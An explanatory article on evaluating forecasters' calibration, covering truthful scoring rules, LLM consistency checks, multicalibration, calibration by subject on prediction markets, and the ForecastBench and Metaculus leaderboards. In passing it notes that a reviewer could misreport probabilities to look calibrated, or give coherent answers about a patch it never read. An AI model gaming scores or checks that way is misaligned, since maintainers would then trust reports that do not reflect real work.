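*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can have all three properties when claims settle one at a time, even if the outcomes are independent. Suppose a reviewer faces ten patches that each have a 50% chance of passing, followed by ten that are certain to pass. One time in 1,024, the first ten all fail. If the reviewer then honestly reports 100% on the rest, its record shows ten claims at 50% with no passes. If it keeps reporting 50%, its record shows ten passes out of twenty, which looks perfectly calibrated. A measure that depends only on the reports and outcomes, and can tell a calibrated record from a miscalibrated one, will give the honest record the higher error. The paper extends the argument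 to measures that also depend on the order of the claims.

The temptation to misreport arises only after rare runs of luck, so the average gain from misreporting can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct measures that make honesty very nearly optimal for long records. They subtract an allowance for luck from an ordinary calibration error and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The allowance also hides real faults. One permitted choice is the fourth root of 1/N, where N is the number of claims, which is 10 percentage points for 10,000 claims. A reviewer that was 5 points overconfident on every claim would then usually get no calibration penalty.

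Qiao and Zhao found that truthfulness also conflicts with protecting people who act on the forecasts. A maintainer who merges patches rated above 70% might want a measure that limits how much worse it could do by following the reports than by treating every patch alike. They prove that a complete measure offering this protection to every such user can't also be truthful, or even close to it, when claims settle one at a time. The maintainer would merge a patch at 71% but not at 69%, so a tiny change in a report can have a large effect. The conflict mostly disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random, because few then fall exactly on anyone's threshold.

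A maintainer can avoid these complications by basing reviewers' pay on the Brier score, which rewards both honesty on each claim and resolution. Calibration is then useful for diagnosing problems in a reviewer's reports. The truthful measures are better suited to developers who have to select or tune a model for calibration itself, and they are far safer for this than ECE.

### Checks before any outcome is known

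A maintainer can find some faults in a reviewer's probabilities before the test results are in. For example, a reviewer contradicts itself if it would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a patch passes and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails, because it would be paying $1.10 for a pair that always returns $1.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into ten automatic tests. One checks whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and another whether two wordings of the same question get the same answer. A third checks conditional probabilities. If a database upgrade has an 80% chance of success, and the patch has a 90% chance of passing if the upgrade succeeds, the chance of both must be 72%.

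To measure how serious a contradiction is, Paleka and colleagues calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning from it. They treat each report as the price in one of Hanson's logarithmic markets. For an event reported at a and its opposite reported at b, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

If the reports are 70% that the patch passes and 40% that it fails, the trader moves the prices to about 65% and 35% and gains 0.011 whether or not the patch passes. Reports of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057, because ten points matter more near certainty.

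Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. They used questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and others generated from news articles, and compared the size of the contradictions with the forecasters' Brier scores on the settled questions:

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
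|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten tests | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also predicted worse. The combined result is only slightly more informative than a model's error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so much of the correlation may reflect general ability. A second way of measuring contradictions gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. The sample has little more than a dozen forecasters, and anyone who picks the best of ten tests will find some high correlations by luck, but the conditional test did well on both sets of questions.

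Coherence doesn't guarantee knowledge either. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the tests, including the one for opposites. That forecaster would fail the conditional test, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second event given the first imply a 25% chance of both. They also replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's consistent prices. This made the forecasts more coherent on the tests used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve them on other tests or make them more accurate.

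Training may work better than correcting the answers afterwards. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou penalised a model during training whenever a bettor could exploit its probabilities. It became more coherent than a model trained on the Brier score, including on kinds of questions outside the training set. Common methods of improving calibration left the contradictions unchanged, so these tests are still useful when a model has a good calibration record. But rewarding coherence alone would have the same weakness as rewarding calibration, because a reviewer can give consistent answers about a patch it has never read.

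The tests are most useful for deciding which answers to check further. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the test for opposites on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites. It failed a question if its answers contradicted each other at least as seriously as giving 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite. When a reviewer contradicts itself that badly about a patch, the maintainer can ask it again or send the patch to someone else before merging.

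## Calibration across categories and over time

A maintainer who checks a reviewer's whole record at once can miss large errors. Suppose a reviewer gives an 80% probability to 100 claims about security, of which 60 are true, and to 100 claims about coding style, all of which are true. Altogether, 160 of the 200 claims (80%) are true, so the reviewer looks perfectly calibrated.

| Claims | Report | Observed frequency | Average Brier score |
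|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 80% | 60% | 0.28 |
| Style | 80% | 100% | 0.04 |
| All 200 | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |

The reviewer would have averaged a Brier score of 0.12 if it had said 60% on security and 100% on style. The score penalises the error, but in Murphy's decomposition of the pooled record the loss appears as poor resolution instead of miscalibration. The maintainer has to draw a separate reliability diagram for each category to find the cause.

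### How many claims a category needs

Separate diagrams need a lot of data. If a reviewer reports r on every claim in a category and a share f come true, a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting the error when the number of independent claims is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{r(1-r)} + 0.84\sqrt{f(1-f)}}{r-f}\right)^2$$

If a reviewer states 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time, the test needs about 137 claims to detect the error reliably. With only 25 claims, it would catch the error about one time in five.

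Testing many categories also produces false alarms. If a reviewer is perfectly calibrated in twenty categories and the maintainer tests each one at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look miscalibrated. Testing only the worst-looking category doesn't help, because the maintainer has in effect searched all twenty to find it. Dividing the 5% by twenty keeps the overall false alarm rate at about 5%, but each category then needs about 255 claims. Choosing a few important categories before looking at the results requires fewer claims.

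### Borrowing from the other categories

Ten claims are too few for a useful calibration diagram of a single category, but ignoring categories can hide miscalibration within them. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each category's estimated error towards the average for all categories, with larger shifts for categories that have fewer claims.

Say a reviewer who reports 80% is overconfident by 5 points on average, and the true errors in different categories vary around that average with a standard deviation τ of 5 points. In a new category, only five of ten claims come true, a gap of 30 points. The pooled estimate is

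$$5 + w\,(30-5), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + r(1-r)/n}$$

With ten claims, w is 0.14 and the estimate is about 8 points. With the same gap over 200 claims, w would be 0.76 and the estimate 24 points. The maintainer can estimate τ from how much more the categories differ than they would by chance.

Pooling will underestimate the error in a small category whose true error is unusually high. If mistakes in that category have serious consequences, the maintainer should run more checks there instead of relying on the pooled estimate.

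### Categories that overlap

A single claim can concern security, Python code and a first-time contributor's work all at once. If the maintainer corrects the reviewer's reports on security and then its reports on Python, the second correction changes some of the security reports and may spoil the first. Multicalibration is the requirement that the reports be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap:

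$$\Pr(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{report} = r,\ \text{claim is in group } g) = r$$

for every report r and every group g.

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) apply multicalibration to language models, crediting the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018). They point out that a model could be overconfident about citations for mathematical theorems and underconfident about the capitals of US states, yet perfectly calibrated overall.

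The basic algorithm rounds the reports to a grid, then searches every combination of a group and a reported probability for the one with the largest squared gap between the reported probability and the observed frequency, weighted by its share of the claims. It shifts those reports to the observed frequency and repeats the search until no large gap is left. Apart from small losses from rounding, every shift improves the Brier score on the claims used for the correction, so the process has to end.

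But a combination may contain only a few claims, in which case the algorithm fits noise. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting all reports above or below some level together. They also stop when the Brier score on a separate set of claims no longer improves, or when the next correction would rest on too few claims.

They tested both versions on four open models from 2022 and 2023. On MMLU, the average Brier score was 0.305 without correction and 0.252 with the basic algorithm. A single smooth adjustment that ignored the groups did better, at 0.228, and the improved algorithm scored 0.225. In a related test, they measured the average squared calibration error within each subject:

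| Subject | No correction | One adjustment for all subjects | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.178 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Computer science | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| History | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

Most of the improvement came from the single adjustment, so these models' errors were largely the same in every subject. Multicalibration still made a noticeable difference in security and computer science. A maintainer should try the single adjustment first and add groups only if doing so improves the score on new claims.

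Calibration can depend on language as much as on subject. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3, a model trained mainly for English, is well calibrated only in English, whereas Aya, a model built for many languages, is overconfident in all of them. A single adjustment to confidence scores might be enough for Aya, but LLaMA3 would probably need a different one for each language.

### Mixed questions with no common outcome

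Every claim in a code review has the same two outcomes, true and false, but forecasting tournaments mix questions about elections, wars and share prices, and the choice of which outcome counts as "yes" may be arbitrary. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) addresses this problem using data from ACE, a four-year tournament on world events sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

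Their method reorders each question's possible answers at random, splits the Brier score into its parts, and averages the parts over many reorderings. The total score never changes, and no arbitrary labelling affects the result. They applied it to four forecasting systems that made daily forecasts on 76 questions:

| System | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 |
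| 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 |

These scores use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2. System 4 had the best calibration but the third-best score, because its forecasts were the worst at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

Merkle and Hartman stress that their method changes what calibration means. Suppose a forecaster says 50% to every question, and things stay as they are 80% of the time. If "no change" is the labelled outcome, the forecaster is off by 30 percentage points. After random relabelling, about half of the labelled outcomes come true, so the forecaster looks calibrated. Where questions have a clear status quo, keeping that label preserves evidence of this error. So a pooled calibration figure for mixed topics can't replace a check for errors within each topic.

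### Market prices by subject

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), the largest recent study of calibration by subject, tested whether the price of a $1 contract on a prediction market matches how often the event happens. It used 64.7 million trades made by the end of 2025 on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange.

| Subject | ECE | Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.147 |
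| Entertainment | 0.022 | 0.160 | 0.087 |
| Finance | 0.016 | 0.156 | 0.083 |
| Weather | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.057 |
| Sports | 0.008 | 0.185 | 0.063 |
| Crypto | 0.007 | 0.174 | 0.073 |

Political prices had by far the worst calibration but the best Brier score, because their resolution was much higher. Ranking subjects by Brier score would have suggested almost the opposite about which prices need correcting. Le estimates that events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and about 69% in weather. These figures weight each trade by its size, and political prices were better calibrated when every trade counted equally.

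Le summarises each set of prices by fitting

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the price and f the chance that the event happens. If a is near zero, a slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. For political contracts about a week before closing, the slope was 1.83, which turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83%.

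Dividing the record by subject may not be enough, because calibration can vary widely within a subject. One to three hours before closing, the overall slope for politics was 0.93, which suggests prices that were slightly too extreme. But contracts about the Trump administration, with 63% of the trades, had a slope of 1.08, and those about the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81. A small number of trades about the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that higher prices went with slightly less likely events.

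The 64.7 million trades contain less information than their number suggests, because many of them concern the same event. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors grew by a factor of about 50, equivalent to having 2,500 times less data. About half of the variation in slopes across subjects, times and trade sizes then turned out to be noise. Partial pooling reduced the political slope's excess over the average from 0.156 to 0.107, still clearly above zero. The average slope on Polymarket, a second exchange, was also higher for politics (1.45) than for sports and crypto (both 1.06), so the political error is probably real. Le doesn't establish its cause or whether it will last.

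### Language models by subject

There is much less evidence on models. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 25 questions in each of six subjects. GPT-5's ECE ranged from 0.09 in geopolitics to 0.26 in sports. But with 25 questions, ten bins and evenly spread confidence reports, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.19, so the differences between subjects could easily be due to chance.

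Some of the other results probably come from a scoring mistake. In geopolitics, GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model always chooses the answer it considers more likely, each right answer costs at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so its score can't be worse than

$$0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34$$

The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 gave its confidence in its own answer, and the researchers treated this number as the probability of "yes" even when the model answered "no".

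The same confusion seems to affect *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), which tested five models from late 2025 on 300 Kalshi questions. Nel reports an ECE of 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once, although 60% of the questions resolved to "no". According to one of Nel's tables, GPT-5.2 was wrong 28% of the time when its stated confidence was above 90%. According to another, it was right only 34% of the time. Both figures make sense if the second is actually the share of "yes" outcomes. GPT-5.2 would then have been overconfident by about 24 points in that range, not the 62 that Nel reports.

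Nel reports Claude's results by subject, with between 1 and 83 questions in each. Claude's Brier score was 0.193 on 83 sports questions and 0.172 on 24 election questions. On 19 questions about whether someone would mention a particular thing, it was 0.357, which is worse than Claude would have scored by answering 50% every time.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports better calibration. All of its selected models had a lower ECE than market prices, which scored 0.069. However, the models' Brier scores were between 0.18 and 0.22, compared with 0.187 for the market.

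A larger comparison by subject comes from Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, who gave six models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without letting them search for information. The table shows Brier scores for three of the models on questions that settled in the second half of 2025 or later:

| Subject | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
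| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the subject matters far more than the version of the model. The scores do vary more by subject, but that doesn't show that the models know more about weather than about sports. On Kalshi, 24% of weather contracts and 41% of sports contracts ended in "yes", so a forecaster who knew only those two rates would score 0.18 on weather and 0.24 on sports. If Polymarket's rates are similar, most of the gap between the two subjects comes from the questions.

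### What has changed when the record changes

A reviewer's calibration can seem to get worse when only its mix of claims has changed. For the reviewer who says 80% to everything, an increase in security claims from half of its work to four fifths lowers the share of its claims that come true from 80% to 68%, even though it judges each kind of claim exactly as before. The maintainer can avoid mistaking this for a change in the reviewer by comparing results within each category, or by weighting the categories the same way in both periods.

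The maintainer can isolate a change in the reporter by giving the old and new versions the same claims. Li and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 and found that the newer version's Brier score was worse by 0.009, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The maintainer should start a new record whenever the model changes, and use partial pooling to draw on data from the old record until the new one is long enough. A reviewer that learns from feedback changes more gradually, so its early mistakes may no longer be a guide to its current reports.

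A model's training also affects comparisons between dates, because it may have learned the outcomes of older questions. Li and colleagues split the Brier scores of the Claude Opus models for questions that settled by the end of 2024 and for those that settled after June 2025:

| | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
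| Outcome uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The models scored better on the later questions even though they were worse at telling which events would happen. Their calibration improved, but the largest part of the gain came from the outcomes being easier to predict. Someone who saw only the total score could have concluded that the models forecast unknown events better than known ones.

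Calibration can also depend on how long a claim has left to run. Le's slopes for Kalshi prices changed differently in each subject:

| Time before closing | Politics | Sports | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 hour | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 24 to 48 hours | 1.52 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| More than a month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.37 |

Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days, but more than a month ahead they were far too close to 50%. If a forecaster with the same tendency moved from predicting next week's matches to predicting next season's, its overall record would get worse even though the forecaster hadn't changed.

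*TruthTensor* (Shahabi, Graham and Isah, 2026) tracks how models' probabilities change while a question is still open, and reports that models with similar accuracy differ markedly in how much their probabilities drift. Drift can be reasonable, since a good forecaster also revises its probabilities when news arrives. We can tell whether the changes improved the forecasts only by comparing them with the outcomes.

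### Windows, discounts and alarms

A maintainer can track calibration over time by computing it over a rolling window, such as the last 100 settled claims. If all 100 were reported at 80% confidence, the observed frequency has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A window of 25 claims responds faster to changes, but its standard error is 8 points.

A discounted average gives older claims gradually less weight. If each claim counts 0.98 times as much as the next one, the average is about as noisy as a plain average of the last 100 claims. If the reviewer's behaviour suddenly changes, then 50 claims later the new behaviour has 64% of the weight in the discounted average and 50% in the plain one. After 100 claims, the old behaviour has dropped out of the plain average but still has 13% of the weight in the discounted one.

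Both methods estimate the current error, but a running total works better if the maintainer mainly wants to know when something has gone wrong. For each claim, the maintainer adds the reported probability minus the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), subtracts an allowance of 0.05, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. For a reviewer who always says 80%, a false claim adds 0.75 and a true one subtracts 0.25. If that reviewer is calibrated, an alarm set at a total of 5 goes off falsely about once every 555 claims. If the share of true claims drops to 70%, the alarm goes off after about 70 claims on average. A second total that uses the outcome minus the reported probability can detect underconfidence.

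The maintainer could instead test the rolling window after every claim, but this has the same problem as testing many categories. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate for one test will produce far more false alarms over hundreds of tests.

### Forecasts that change before settlement

A reviewer may revise its probability several times before a claim settles. Suppose one reviewer spends four days giving a patch a 50% chance of passing and the next six giving it 90%, while another says 80% throughout, and the patch passes. If only the last report counts, the first reviewer wins, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.04. If the daily scores are averaged, the first reviewer gets 0.106 and the second wins. Averaging rewards reviewers for being right early, when a forecast is often most useful.

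The ACE tournament scored a forecast on every day that a question was open. It averaged the daily scores for each question, then averaged those results over all the questions. For yes-or-no questions, this amounts to

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}(r_{ij}-\text{outcome}_j)^2$$

where J is the number of questions and n_j is the number of days that question j was open. Averaging all the daily scores in one step would have given a question that lasted a year fifty times the weight of one that lasted a week.

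However, some questions in the tournament, such as whether two countries would come into conflict by the end of the year, closed as soon as the event happened. This created the same flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found in Good Judgment Open's scoring, and dividing by the planned number of days fixes it here too.

Daily scores add few independent tests of calibration. Each ACE system made 8,968 forecasts, but on only 76 questions, so error bars should come from resampling whole questions. Merkle and Hartman's method requires every forecaster to report on the same questions at the same times. If reviewers choose when to report, the maintainer can carry each report forward until the next one, but has to decide separately how to handle the days before the first report.

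### When some claims settle sooner

A record can also be biased because some outcomes become known earlier than others. Suppose a reviewer gives each patch a 70% chance of going 90 days without a bug report, and is perfectly calibrated. A bug report settles the claim as false immediately, but no claim can settle as true until its 90 days are up, so every claim settled in the first 90 days is false. If one patch arrives each day and bug reports are spread evenly over each patch's 90 days, the record after 180 days contains 63 true claims and about 40 false ones. The reviewer appears to be right 61% of the time instead of 70%.

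The bias goes the other way for claims that something will happen by a deadline. These claims can come true early but can't fail early, so a calibrated forecaster looks underconfident. Sorting forecasts by the time left until settlement causes a similar problem, because the forecaster didn't know when the question would settle. Every forecast made in the last week before an early "yes" concerns an event that was about to happen. Le counts back from when each contract closed, so early closings could explain part of the pattern in the slopes.

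The maintainer can remove the bias by grouping claims by the date of the report and adding each group to the record only after the deadline has passed for every claim in it. With a 90-day deadline, the newest results will be at least three months old. To get an earlier warning, the maintainer can ask for the probability that each patch will go 14 days without a bug report, and score those forecasts separately.

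## What public forecasting leaderboards show

Public leaderboards score hundreds of AI systems on how well they forecast elections, wars and prices. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of the best known, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Metaculus runs another, FutureEval, which compares AI systems with professional forecasters.

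### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, ForecastBench asks for probabilities on 500 yes-or-no questions, half of them "dataset questions" and half "market questions" (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). A program writes the dataset questions from templates and public data series. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots over a certain 30 days than its average for the past year. The market questions come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date.

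The institute builds each set of questions about ten days before forecasts are due and records the price of each market question that day. Entrants to its main leaderboard, the tournament board, see this price and may search the web, combine several models or use any other tool. The institute scores their forecasts as the questions settle, updates the board every night, and weights the two types of question equally.

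New entries don't appear on the tournament board until 50 days after they first submit forecasts, because earlier rankings are too unreliable. Luck still affects rankings after that. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed forum analysis, cites the institute's finding that about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions at 50 days stay there. A preliminary board shows entries after about ten days but covers only dataset questions.

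### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different questions. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty. For a market question on the tournament board, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due.

Suppose that price was 90% and an entrant said 80%. If the event happens, the entrant's Brier score is 0.04 and the market's is 0.01, for an adjusted score of 0.03. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.81, for an adjusted score of −0.17. Lower is better, and zero means the entrant did as well as the market. The adjustment doesn't depend on the entrant's report, so the score is still strictly proper.

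Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasts themselves. It uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's usual error, the question's difficulty and chance:

$$\text{Brier}_{ij} = a_i + d_j + \text{noise}$$

Suppose superforecasters scored 0.08 on the 2024 questions and an old model scored 0.13. On the 2026 questions, the old model scored 0.18 and a new one 0.14. The old model's results suggest that the 2026 questions are harder by 0.05, so the new model would have scored about 0.09 in 2024, slightly worse than the superforecasters.

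That reasoning fails if the old model has got worse at forecasting because its knowledge is out of date. The institute tries to prevent this by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once its training data are more than a year old. But Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in the ranking falls when forecasters have few questions in common. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had none in common, so they could be compared only through other models.

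In the institute's simulations, the method's rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. On real market questions, the method is biased in favor of entrants when the market's error is large. Dominus found that when the market's error rises by 0.10, the average entrant's error rises by only about 0.07. Correcting for this would barely change the superforecasters' adjusted market score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

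### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted these scores into a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

The index is 100 for perfect foresight, 50 for always saying 50%, and 0 for complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. It is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't gets every question right, but has an index of only 51.

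Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because a better Brier score always gives a better index. A reader pointed out to the Forecasting Research Institute that this doesn't follow, and the institute conceded the error. For a single question, the index is

$$100 \times \left(1 - |r - \text{outcome}|\right)$$

which is the linear score again, with its incentive to claim certainty.

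The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows. The square root makes a variable Brier score more attractive than a steady one with the same average, and exaggeration makes the score more variable. For two independent questions with a 70% chance each, the best report is still 100% on both. For ten such questions, it is about 72%. Over hundreds of questions, luck hardly affects the average Brier score, so the best report almost exactly matches the forecaster's belief.

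In an addendum published on 5 March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues explain why the mistake didn't affect the rankings. The institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the forecaster with the lower average always has the higher index. The order could change if the institute calculated an index for each question and then averaged those. Suppose seven of ten events happen, and one forecaster says 70% every time while another says 100%. Their average Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.30, so the first forecaster ranks higher, with an index of 54 against 45. Averaging an index for each question would give them 58 and 70, and the overconfident forecaster would rank higher.

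### How an index can fall when the forecasts stay the same

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Adjusted scores can be negative, which would make the square root impossible. Before taking it, the institute therefore adds a constant C, the market's average error on all the settled market questions:

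$$\text{market index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{adjusted score} + C}\right)$$

As new questions settled, C rose by 37%, which lowered everyone's index. Dominus worked this out from the institute's published files:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average error, C | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
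| Index for matching the market on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The change in C can't affect the ranking on a given day, because the institute adds the same number to every entrant's score. But it makes indexes from different months misleading to compare, so adjusted scores are better for tracking progress. Between April and August, the best AI entry went from about 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better in adjusted scores, while the best AI index rose only from 75.8 to 76.6.

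### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In October 2025, the best AI entry on ForecastBench had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably already caught up.

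The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases the claim in its title on a test of whether each leading entry was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top entry (from Cassi AI), 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Gaps like these would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time the institute had seen an AI do so.

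A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, since a test with few questions can miss real differences. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled by August. The 95% interval Dominus calculated for the superforecasters' adjusted score corresponds to an index between about 73 and 80, so Cassi, at 76.6, could be clearly better or clearly worse than they are. The institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It also warns that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

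Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so competes with these systems, replied a week later with *Not So Fast*. The reply objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts are two years old. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that they do better in teams, and that they seldom updated their forecasts. It also says that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, require no more judgement than the dataset questions.

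The age of the human forecasts is a serious problem, as the institute admits. The point about teams is weaker, because the human entry is the median of several forecasters' answers. One reader of the post by Bastani and colleagues objected that this gives the humans an advantage over a single model, since a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. Cassi's system also combines several models, so its comparison with the superforecasters is fairer in that respect. But the comparison shows parity only with a fairly small group who had little time, not with superforecasters at their best.

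Which board a claim refers to also matters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one still was in April. By July, 17 entries were above them on that board. The institute considers these early results robust, but they cover only dataset questions, where a computer's ability to look up and process large amounts of data helps most.

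The institute announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, along with questions to be answered with a range of values. No results seem to have been published yet. The results should answer the objection about old forecasts, but Good Judgment expects the design to have the same flaws as before.

### What copying the market price would score

Good Judgment's most important objection is that nobody knows how much the top entries rely on the market prices they receive. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

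Dominus calculated that an entrant that copied every price it was shown would have earned an index of 70.93 on market questions in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the tournament board, 204 scored no better. The superforecasters, who had also seen market prices, beat that score by 4.67 points, and Cassi beat it by 5.67.

The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Adding the price raised their median index from 51.5, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, to 68.1. The models would have scored higher still by repeating the price, so their adjustments to it reduced accuracy.

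Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. However, the test scored entries against the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). An entrant that copied the older price exactly would therefore look worse than the market. The 527 entries may also include some of the institute's own runs that saw no price. The test shows that very few entries beat an up-to-date market, but it doesn't prove that the others failed to improve on the price they were given. The 70.93 baseline is a better test of that.

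Without the correction for multiple tests, Cassi beat the due-date price with a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters with 0.017. Dominus considers the uncorrected figures fair because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That reason is sound for the superforecasters, who were the planned comparison, but less convincing for Cassi, which got attention because it already had the best market score on largely the same questions.

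A score above the baseline also doesn't show where the improvement came from. An entrant that submitted the latest price would have scored 72.3 in August without any forecasting of its own. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market, but the system relied heavily on market data. In contrast, Good Judgment's own superforecasters gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low nineties. They were right, but one success can't show whether their forecast was calibrated or overconfident.

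### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

FutureEval avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy them.

Its peer score is based on the logarithmic score. For a question with n forecasters, forecaster i gets

$$100 \times \left(\ln r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \ln r_j\right)$$

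where each r is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. If three forecasters gave it 90%, 60% and 50%, their peer scores are about +50, −11 and −39, which add up to zero. Honest reports still give the best expected score. Metaculus calculates these scores from the forecasts standing when a question closes.

With only two participants, the result is a head-to-head score. Metaculus used this score to compare the median forecast of ten professionals with the median forecast of ten bots on yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots that had done best on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team.

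| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
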